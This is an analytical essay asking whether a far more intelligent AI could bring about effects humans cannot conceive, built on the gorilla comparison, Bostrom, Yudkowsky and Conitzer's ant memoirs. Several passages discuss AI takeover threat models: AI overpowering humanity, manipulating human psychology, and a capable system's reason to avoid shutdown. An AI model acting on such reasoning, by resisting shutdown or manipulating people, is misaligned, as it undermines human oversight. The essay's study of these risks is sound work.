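# Could a more intelligent system bring about effects that humans cannot conceive? The comparison with humans and other animals

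## The question and the argument from other animals

The animal comparison is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be to humans what humans are to other animals. Humans make vaccines, mortgages and nuclear weapons, which chimpanzees and ants cannot think about. Some computer scientists and philosophers infer that an AI far more intelligent than any human could likewise bring about effects that humans cannot conceive. If this inference is sound, people trying to forecast what such systems might do, or to contain them, cannot list every possible outcome.

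### The gorillas of Kahuzi-Biéga

Kahuzi-Biéga National Park is in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2021 the Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* put the world population of Grauer's gorilla, the largest gorilla subspecies, at 6,800, with 3,815 of them in the park and adjacent forests.

Whether these animals survive depends largely on events far from the forest. Miners illegally dig coltan in the park. Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal that manufacturers use in smartphones, computers and aircraft engines, according to the German broadcaster DW. In *Kahuzi-Biéga National Park* (2025), the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rated the park's outlook "critical" and described how the trade harms the gorillas. Armed groups tax the miners and sell them protection, the camps break up the forest, and the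 miners hunt. Rangers removed more than 1,300 snares in 2023. Legal decisions also affect the gorillas. In 2022 the Congolese conservation agency agreed to manage the park jointly with the Wildlife Conservation Society, and in July 2024 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on the government to return ancestral land inside the park to the Batwa, an Indigenous people.

CIR's *From coltan to coal* reports that satellite images show 25 square kilometres of deforestation at Kahuzi-Biéga between January 2025 and January 2026. Leral.net's *RDC : le parc de Kahuzi-Biega et ses gorilles menacés par la guerre* (2026) reports that by September 2026 nobody knew how many gorillas were left in the park.

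A gorilla can see a felled tree and feel a wire snare, and perhaps it can learn to avoid both. It cannot represent the price of tantalum, a militia's tax or a ruling on land rights, so it cannot trace the felled tree back to its causes or act on them. The gorilla may perceive the effect itself, and what it fails to grasp is mostly how the effect came about.

Human activity can also help gorillas in ways that they are just as unable to conceive. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that mountain gorillas, the other eastern subspecies, increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now. Grauer's gorillas declined by roughly 60 percent over about the last twenty years. Vets, rangers, cross-border agreements and tourism revenue account for much of the mountain gorillas' recovery. Communities near the animals receive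 a share of what tourists pay to see them, according to a Ugandan wildlife official cited in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). Senckenberg's researchers expect that the gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting the animals.

### How far human dominance goes

Eastern gorillas are an extreme case of a general pattern, and one way to measure that pattern is biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. Humans make up 36 percent of the world's mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals, including whales, 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The wild figure is the least certain because, for land mammals, it is based on population reports for about 6 percent of species and a statistical model for the rest. An error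 there would probably change the wild share by only a few percentage points.

Most of this shift is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. Individual human brains can hardly have changed much in 170 years, so humans' greater intelligence may be an incomplete explanation of the shift.

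Population counts show a similar pattern. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026, more than a million for every Grauer's gorilla. The last completed censuses found 1,063 mountain gorillas, or one for nearly eight million people. *Apes Overview* gives a minimum of 15,000 to 20,000 bonobos, though researchers had surveyed only 30 percent of the species' historic range. Nearly all great apes are declining. Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* reports that when the United Nations' great ape partnership and the IUCN reviewed the 14 subspecies, only the mountain gorilla was increasing, and more than half were shrinking by over 4 percent a year.

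### Intelligence and superintelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to work out actions that achieve goals across many kinds of situation. AI researchers settled on a similar definition decades ago. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, a machine is more intelligent the better it is at choosing actions likely to achieve its goals. The definition does not require consciousness, feeling or thinking the way humans do.

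The argument also does not treat intelligence as a single quantity. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, so placing both on one scale makes no sense. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, yet this has not protected them from humans. On Russell's view, then, one species can have overwhelming power over another without outperforming it on every mental test.

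A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word common, distinguished three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At a million times human speed, a system would get through about a thousand years of thinking in one working day.
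- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group across very general fields. A company or a scientific community is a weak version.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, in roughly the way that human thought is better than a chimpanzee's.

Only the quality form is modelled directly on the gap between species. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already described the problem with speed alone in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. If not, a very fast human-like mind might likewise be bound by whatever limits human thought has. Bostrom offers a partial answer: he thinks any of the three forms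 could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two, so a fast system might build a better one even if it could not become one by thinking harder.

### Where the comparison comes from

The worry that machines might surpass their makers is older than the comparison with animals. In a 1951 lecture, the computer scientist Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine better than humans at every such task could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument bears on how far AI might surpass humans.

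Vinge introduced the comparison with other animals. He could describe what would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence only by analogy, and he compared it to the rise of humankind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later argued in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees. People usually imagine the scale as running only from one of those humans to the other, he wrote. If he is right, a machine that reached the human range might pass through it quickly, with a great deal of room above it.

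At the front of his book, Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. Russell gave this comparison its usual name, the "gorilla problem", as Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* notes. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and their descendants live with the result. Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. Humans therefore face the problem of permanently keeping power over entities more powerful than themselves.

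Writers on AI risk still use the comparison. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begin *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by treating intelligence as humanity's special power among animals. They then argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, quite possibly to methods nobody had anticipated. Other writers are more cautious about the comparison. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because people can steer how AI develops, whereas chimpanzees never steered human evolution.

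Most of these writers are concerned with whether AI could gain power over humans, which is a separate question from whether it could do things humans cannot conceive. An AI could come to dominate humans by means that ordinary people would understand, such as money, blackmail or large numbers of drones. It could also do something in a laboratory that no human can make sense of, without gaining power over anybody. A finding that superhuman systems only ever do comprehensible things would therefore refute the claim about inconceivable effects but would not resolve the gorilla problem.

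### The argument in five premises

Writers who use the comparison rarely spell it out. Set out in full, the version that concerns inconceivable effects needs five premises:

1. Humans produce effects that other animals cannot conceive.
2. Humans can do this because they are more intelligent than other animals.
3. An AI could exceed humans in intelligence by a comparable margin.
4. The world still holds effects of this kind to be found, meaning effects that humans cannot conceive.
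5. Such an AI could reach some of those effects in practice.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could bring about effects that humans cannot conceive.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 state that such a system is possible, that the effects exist, and that the system could reach them. The conclusion follows from these three alone. Premises 1 and 2, about humans and other animals, give a reason to believe the other three, because they describe the one known case in which a gap in intelligence (if that is what it was) made possible effects that the less intelligent side could not conceive.

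If premise 1 is false, the conclusion has no precedent and must rest on theory alone. The premise could be false if other animals could, with enough help, grasp what humans do, or if "cannot conceive" means something so weak that it applies equally between two humans.

Premise 2 would fail if hands, large populations or the knowledge that each generation passes to the next explained most of the difference between humans and other animals. Greater intelligence alone would then give no reason to expect a similar difference between AI systems and humans. Defenders of the argument could still rebuild it around the real cause, but they would have to show that AI systems could have more of that cause than humans do.

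Premise 3 could fail because nobody builds such a system, or because no system could exceed humans by a comparable margin. Human minds might already have passed a threshold beyond which minds differ only in speed and memory. Advanced AI would then resemble a huge research institute that never stops working. Its results would constantly surprise people, but they could follow the explanations with enough patience.

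Premise 4 would fail if the world were like noughts and crosses. A careful adult never loses that game, and even unlimited intelligence would give an opponent no advantage, because there is nothing more to discover about it. Nobody thinks the physical world is that limited. A more serious possibility is that much remains to be discovered, but humans could understand all of it once shown it. The conclusion would then be false, however intelligent the machine.

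If premise 5 alone fails, an AI might work out that some extraordinary effect is possible but lack the energy, materials, experiments or time to produce it. Humans face the same limit, as the tantalum example shows. An engineer who understood every component of a phone could not make one alone with bare hands in the forest at Kahuzi-Biéga.

This structure affects how to combine degrees of belief. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives premise 3 a probability of 80 percent, premise 4 the same probability if premise 3 is true, and premise 5 the same if both are true. That person should give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. It would be a mistake to multiply by 0.8 twice more for premises 1 and 2, which would give about 33 percent, because the conclusion can be true without them. Doubts about the animal evidence should instead lower confidence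 in premises 3 to 5.

### What a system could do and what it would want

All five premises concern ability and leave open what an AI would try to do. The usual reason for separating the two is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

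The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell replies that it might understand, but that this would not help, because its goal never included the things people were losing. He does allow one link between ability and aims, which is that a capable system with almost any objective has reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve much afterwards.

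The gorillas illustrate the difference between having an ability and how it is used. Humans had roughly the same abilities when the Grauer's gorilla declined and when the mountain gorilla recovered a short distance away. The outcomes differed because of what people wanted and how they organised themselves to get it. Similarly, an AI that could bring about effects humans cannot conceive might use that ability to cure a disease by a route no doctor could have thought of.

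## What it means for an effect to lie beyond someone's conception

Someone may be able to conceive of an effect but not of a means of producing it. A householder in the tenth century could want a cool room in August but could not conceive of a compressor. The wish for cooling was already old, since Persian builders had stored ice under domes from about 500 BC. A chimpanzee can conceive of neither a financial crash nor the means of causing one, because it has no notion of money, debt or price. It therefore cannot want a crash, fear one or notice that one is happening.

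The phrase "effects that humans cannot conceive" could refer to effects that people can imagine but don't know how to produce, or to effects that they cannot imagine at all. People who can conceive of an effect can ask for it, check whether it has happened and take precautions against it, even if they have no idea how anyone would bring it about. They can do none of these things if they cannot conceive of the effect. Most of what people hope for or fear from advanced AI, such as cures, deaths and lost elections, is something they can conceive of.

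People sometimes conceive of an effect but wrongly rule it out. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. He could describe the missing knowledge exactly, but he lacked the spectroscope, an instrument that identifies substances from their light. Within fifty years of his death, most of astronomy depended on it. In a 1962 essay reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke did not blame Comte, because he thought no one could have imagined the instrument.

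### Three grades of option

An option is a course of action that is open to an agent, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Options can lie beyond an observer to different degrees, depending on how much help the observer would need to see that they work:

- An **unforeseen option** is one that observers would not have thought of, but can see will work once someone shows it to them.
- An **unrecognisable option** is one that observers would not expect to work even when they see the full plan, until someone tells them further facts.
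- An **ungraspable option** is one that observers could not understand even after someone had explained every relevant fact.

The article *Cognitive uncontainability* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), describes a weak and a strong form of uncontainability. In the weak form, people cannot think of all the agent's possible strategies, so some of its options are unforeseen. In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people lack and can use them to build strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful, so some of its options are unrecognisable.

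Ungraspable options go further than either form. The discussion forum LessWrong leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to humans even after they had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee looking at one. It doesn't count simulating another mind's thinking rule by rule as understanding, since a person with enough paper could in principle do this but might not grasp any of the thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether human minds are closed to some ideas in this way.

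All three grades depend on the observer, the time and the subject. The same agent may have unrecognisable options in medicine and none in a board game. Surprise alone is poor evidence of greater intelligence because, as Arbital notes, a program that is less competent than a person overall can still surprise that person by searching where people seldom look.

The grades concern how well someone can judge a plan before anyone carries it out. A tenth-century visitor standing in front of a working air conditioner would soon agree that it cooled the room, even with no idea why. Where people can safely try a plan, an unrecognisable option is much less of a problem.

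### The air conditioner, step by step

Writers on this subject return to the air conditioner because everyone today knows that it works. As Penn State's *10.4 How Air Conditioners Work* explains, the machine does not create cold. It moves heat from inside the house to outside, using a fluid with a low boiling point, called a refrigerant, that circulates in a closed loop:

1. Cold refrigerant enters a coil indoors as a liquid at low pressure. A fan blows room air over the coil. The liquid absorbs heat from the air and boils into a gas, and the air goes back into the room cooler.
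2. A compressor, which the Department of Energy describes as a pump driven by an electric motor, squeezes the gas. This raises both its pressure and its temperature, until it is hotter than the air outdoors.
3. The hot gas flows through a second coil, outdoors. It gives up heat to the outside air and condenses into a liquid, still at high pressure.
4. The liquid passes through a small opening. Its pressure drops sharply, which cools it, and it returns to the indoor coil.

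The refrigerant therefore boils at a low temperature and condenses at a high one, and the change in pressure makes this possible.

A tenth-century observer would know that wet skin feels cold in a breeze, but not that a boiling liquid absorbs a large amount of heat without getting hotter, an idea the chemist Joseph Black introduced around 1762. The observer also would not know that a liquid's boiling point rises with pressure, that squeezing a gas heats it, that fluids with a suitable boiling point exist, or that electricity can drive a pump.

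Now suppose that this observer receives a blueprint that is accurate in every dimension. It shows a loop of tubing, a pump, two fans and a small hole. No ice or cold water enters the house, and the pump makes the fluid hotter, which seems to work against cooling. From what people then knew, a good engineer might reasonably conclude that fluid circulating through the house would end up as warm as the house. The drawing does not show the facts about how matter behaves that make the machine work. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a 2022 list of dangers from AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), when he writes that the design exploits laws of physics that its viewers do not know.

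The air conditioner eventually became recognisable. William Cullen demonstrated artificial refrigeration in Glasgow in 1748, and Oliver Evans designed a refrigeration machine in 1805. Someone who had followed this work could probably have looked at the blueprint in 1810 and seen what the coils were for, though the electric motor would have puzzled them. Human brains had not changed since the tenth century, so a gap in knowledge alone can make an option unrecognisable, even when both sides are equally intelligent. This helps the case for AI in one respect, because a system could create such a gap by making discoveries faster than people, even if its mind worked much like theirs. But people closed this gap by learning, so the example does not support the idea of ungraspable options.

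Clarke's essay gives a starker case. He imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He thought that all four would understand a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over their surprise at the workmanship, but that a television or a nuclear reactor would baffle them. He argued that they would be missing facts, and that complexity had little to do with it. Almost nothing is simpler than pushing two lumps of metal together, but if a physicist in 1890 had been told that doing this with two pieces of uranium 235 would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal, he could have argued that this was nonsense because the figure was over a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could supply.

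Clarke overstated his case when he added that the components of such devices would be incomprehensible to anyone born before the twentieth century. Lise Meitner, who helped to explain nuclear fission in 1939, was born in 1878. The physicists of her youth could not have recognised fission as an option, but some of them lived to understand it.

In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, the writer Kevin Kelly extended Clarke's exercise. He suggested that people can anticipate an invention when it resembles something familiar that they can picture. An ancient observer could have compared a genetically modified crop to ordinary breeding, but knew of nothing like DNA fingerprinting. If Kelly is right, the most baffling future inventions would rely on forces that people cannot see. He admits that his choices are subjective, and he knew of no data behind Clarke's, so the pattern is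 only a plausible guess.

### From noughts and crosses to the human mind

A careful adult can foresee every outcome in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and never loses. The American Mathematical Society's *Looking ahead* explains that if X opens in the centre and O replies in the middle of an edge, X can force a win, while a reply in a corner leads to a forced draw. In 1912 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo announced that a much wider class of games also has forced outcomes.

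These outcomes are forced only while the players stick to the game. LessWrong's *logical game* describes a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules as its only laws of physics. Players in an actual match have far more options, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some for chess: annoy the opponent, offer candy as a bribe, swap pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. These tactics would at most be unforeseen, because anyone who hears the plan can see at once how it might work.

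Alignment Forum's *rich domain* calls a domain "rich" if it has too many possibilities for people to search them all for the best strategies, and if what people know of its workings doesn't let them easily rule things out. The large number of possibilities is enough to produce unforeseen options, but unrecognisable ones also depend on the gaps in what people know. The page ranks noughts and crosses played in the real world as richer than the pure game of Go, although Go has vastly more positions.

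Human psychology is a common example of a rich domain. In the list MIRI published, Yudkowsky mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, mania and afterimages as signs that people understand their own minds poorly. An afterimage is a very small example of an unrecognisable option, because someone who had never experienced one would have no reason to expect that staring at a red patch and then at a white wall would produce a greenish patch on the wall. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence contending with humans in this domain would defeat them with strategies whose workings they would not understand even if they saw them.

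The examples make it likely that people have overlooked some ways of influencing a mind, but they give little evidence of how powerful those ways are. Most illusions fade when the viewer looks away, and the strongest known methods of changing what people do, such as threats, money and friendship, are familiar to everyone. Someone who expects an AI to defeat humans this way must also believe that some undiscovered method is strong and reliable, and that the AI could find it without long experimentation on people.

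LessWrong gives a more general reason to expect unrecognisable options. Earlier generations were wrong to think they knew every force that mattered. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe. But some domains are so well understood that certain kinds of surprise seem impossible. Chemists, for example, have good reason to believe that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing them.

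### Expecting success without predicting the moves

It may be reasonable to expect an agent to find an option that nobody can describe in advance. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

The same essay discusses what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player who tries to guess the next move will guess the same one for both men, the move that looks best to a weak player. But a weak player who believes Kasparov is better will predict a different result, giving more probability to positions in which Kasparov has won. Kasparov could prove that belief wrong by losing.

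Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state of mind named after Vernor Vinge. As an agent becomes more intelligent, observers grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The page illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using those probabilities. The observer makes the same prediction for each player's next move but should expect Deep Blue to play far better.

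A surprising move also has opposite implications in the two games. Deep Blue picks the move that it estimates has the best chance of winning. If that move looked poor to the observer, the program most likely found something the observer missed, so the observer's own prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the randomly chosen move is probably just bad, and the observer's prospects improve.

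In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a short proof that no person could exactly predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This reasoning does not hold for simple tasks, since anyone can predict a perfect player's replies at noughts and crosses. It is more persuasive for decisions across many difficult subjects, though even there Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions may do better than chance.

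Knowing that an agent is clever is not enough to infer that it will succeed. Yudkowsky says that to predict that he will reach the airport, he must know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do so and knows the city. A reader commenting on his essay pointed out that a track record can be evidence of skill, as with Kasparov's many wins against ordinary masters. Evidence can also come from a model of how the agent works. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible moves and that it would choose those that led towards a win.

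There must also be a route to the goal. The best driver in the city cannot drive to an airport on an island with no bridge. Kasparov would lose at noughts and crosses if he took over O's position after the bad reply on the edge and his opponent knew the game. A future superintelligence would by definition be highly skilled at cognitive tasks, but the definition provides no track record in fields where nobody has yet achieved anything and cannot guarantee that a given goal is reachable. "It would find a way" therefore assumes part of what the argument needs to prove, namely that undiscovered ways exist (premise 4) and that the system could use them (premise 5).

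### The objection that nothing could count against the claim

Critics can fairly ask what could refute an argument that relies on options nobody can describe. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), which carries essays by Scott Alexander, describes a typical exchange. Sober commentators say that some feats attributed to superintelligence may be physically impossible. The speculators reply that "everything is physically impossible when you're 800 IQ points too dumb". They add that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

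This reply is too general, because it can be used against any obstacle and to support any conclusion. If one indescribable option might let an AI overpower humanity, another might let humanity stop the AI, or let the AI get everything it wants without affecting anyone. Nobody can compare how likely these options are without knowing something about them.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it develops long theories about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist. They don't demand evidence from an actual superintelligence, but they do ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They mainly criticize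 the book's account of what AI systems would want, but the same standard is reasonable for claims about what AI systems could do.

Claims about skill can meet that standard, as the Kasparov example shows, and so can claims about unrecognisable options. Researchers could collect plans from an AI system, ask specialists how likely each is to work, and then carry the plans out. If plans that the specialists had dismissed kept succeeding, and did so more often than dismissed plans from human experts, this would be direct evidence that the system had unrecognisable options in that field. Consistently accurate estimates from the specialists would be evidence against it.

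People who believe in unforeseen options also need not believe that anything might happen. Arbital rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds superior to their own. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy quotes Nick Bostrom, who expected competing superintelligences to behave in some ways as economic theory predicts, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. A claim that rules out some outcomes would be wrong if one of them occurred.

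These replies defend the general claim that an AI might have options people have missed, but they do not justify relying on such options to fill a gap in a specific prediction. Someone who predicts that an AI will do a particular thing by a particular date, but cannot say how, still needs a track record or a model of the system's skill. Claims about options that humans cannot grasp remain the hardest to test, because when people fail to understand an explanation, the cause may be a limit of the human mind, but it may equally be a bad explanation or too little time.

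### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer observes that a human author cannot give a direct example of an option humans could never have dreamed of, because describing it would show that a human could conceive it. He therefore uses an analogy in which ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them, and asks how the ants could have done this well by their own standards. He uses the ants' standards rather than human views of what is good for ants because people likewise want an AI to follow human wishes. He presents seven fictional memoirs by humans in the ants' service.

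In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They do these jobs gladly and never study anything else, so when a disease spreads through the colonies they don't know what to do. In the next, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what a farm is. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, an outcome readers can foresee.

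In several memoirs, the humans then work under restrictions meant to prevent such outcomes, and each time a fungus kills many ants that the humans could have saved. In one, the humans study disease but keep to their old tasks. In another, they may only pass on information, and they cannot explain infectious disease to an ant. In a third, they may act on their knowledge as long as the ants could recognise the action itself. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

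The last two memoirs let the humans do far more. In one, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but the humans may do anything else to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep a single species safe, though the ants do not know what a planet is. This arrangement rules out moving ants to slightly different hills on other planets, which they might have liked. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in this case, since an ant that could understand the question would no longer be an ant in the relevant sense.

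The difference between effect and means helps explain why the memoirs go wrong in different ways. During the fungus outbreak, the ants can conceive of the effect they want, which is fewer ant deaths, but not of the cure. An instruction that named this outcome might have saved them, though the anteater farms show how badly a simple measure of success can go wrong. In the case of near-light-speed travel, the ants cannot conceive of the effect itself, so they could not have asked for it or forbidden it.

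Conitzer concludes that instructing a superintelligence sensibly would be very hard even if it were willing to obey. He suggests that the task may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. One of these is whether moral realism is true, that is, whether some facts about right and wrong do not depend on anyone's opinion. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover those facts, and people could more comfortably leave decisions to it. But Conitzer asks whether they would accept the answer if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards. He still thinks that a long period of reflection, or help from less advanced AI, might lead to a good approximate solution, like those computer scientists often find for problems they do not expect to solve exactly in a reasonable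 time.

He also wonders whether alignment researchers usually have so large a gap in mind, and considers several smaller ones:

- AI might end up only somewhat better than people, understanding every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study.
- It might far exceed people in particular abilities, such as engineering or speed, while remaining weaker in others.
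- It might imitate people well enough to be dangerous while understanding little.
- It might be no superintelligence itself but capable of building one.
- It might surpass people intellectually while having no access to what it is like to be human.

Conitzer finds the case of uneven abilities more realistic than the case where AI has little further to go. He sees no good reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important, and he mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. Methods that would fail for the ants might be adequate for these smaller gaps, and he thinks researchers should say which gap they mean.

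His memoirs stipulate that the ants cannot understand, so they show what would follow if some options were beyond understanding, but they give no evidence that humans would face such options. Unlike the ants, which cannot ask what a fungus is or spend ten years learning biology, the tenth-century householder could have learned from a patient enough teacher why the blueprint worked, and then decided whether to build the machine.

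## What gave humans their power over other animals

The argument's first two premises are that humans produce effects other animals cannot conceive, and that they can do so because they are more intelligent. Hardly anyone doubts that humans are in some sense the most intelligent animal, but researchers disagree about how much of their power comes from intelligence.

One explanation is that each human can think in ways that no ape can, and that spears, farms and cities followed from this. Another is that humans owe their power to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, beyond what one individual could invent. Language, imitation and cooperation keep this process going. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is the best-known statement of the cultural explanation. In the strong form of this explanation,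 a human who inherited no knowledge or technique would achieve little more than a chimpanzee.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If better brains explain human power | If cumulative culture explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Young children and apes solving problems with objects | Children do much better | They do about equally well |
| Young children and apes learning from others | Children do better, as they do at everything | Children do much better, and this is the main difference |
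| Timing | Power comes soon after the modern brain | Power comes late and grows with the stock of knowledge |
| People cut off from other groups | They keep or reinvent what they need | They lose skills, although their brains stay the same |
| Other species | The cleverer species usually has the upper hand | Cleverness alone gives little advantage |

### Neurons

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so brain size cannot explain humans' power over other animals. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant. Its brain weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain, and had 257 billion neurons, compared with an average of 86 billion in humans. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the extra neurons may help control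 the trunk. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that humans rely on for language and planning, had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the 16.3 billion in humans. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think the number of neurons in the cortex explains why humans outthink animals with bigger brains.

Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* In the cortex, humans have roughly twice as many neurons as other great apes, a difference of about 8 billion, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of any primate brain with that many neurons. Anatomists have found no new part in it that would explain how humans came to invent vaccines or mortgages. Having twice as many cortical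 neurons might still matter a great deal, but the counts alone can't show whether it does.

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, sampled the brains of long-finned pilot whales and estimated that they have more neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, than any other mammal studied, including humans. A 2025 paper, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, gives that estimate as over 37 billion but disputes it, and predicts only about 3 billion based on a different counting method. It is hard to draw conclusions from estimates that differ more than tenfold. The human figure is also somewhat uncertain, since three studies reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. If the high count for pilot whales is right, a species can have twice as many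 cortical neurons as humans and never build anything, though pilot whales also lack hands and fire.

### Children and apes on the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking hidden food or choosing the right tool, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, while the children did better than both ape species on the social ones. This is very close to what the culture explanation predicts.

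Later results make the tie on physical tasks less impressive. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens have since done about as well as apes too. Either monkeys, ravens, apes and toddlers all understand the physical world about equally well, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences, in which case the tie is weak evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees understand it equally well.

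Age also complicates the comparison, because there is no age at which humans have a mature brain but no culture. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly grown, while a two-year-old child has most of its mental development ahead. Testing adult humans would remove that objection but raise a worse one, because adults have had decades of schooling, conversation and practice with tools.

Chimpanzees seemed to beat adult humans on a test of memory for digits, an example Stuart Russell has used. In work by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, also in 2007, a touch screen showed five numerals for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got nearly 80 percent right, and university students got 40 percent, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*.

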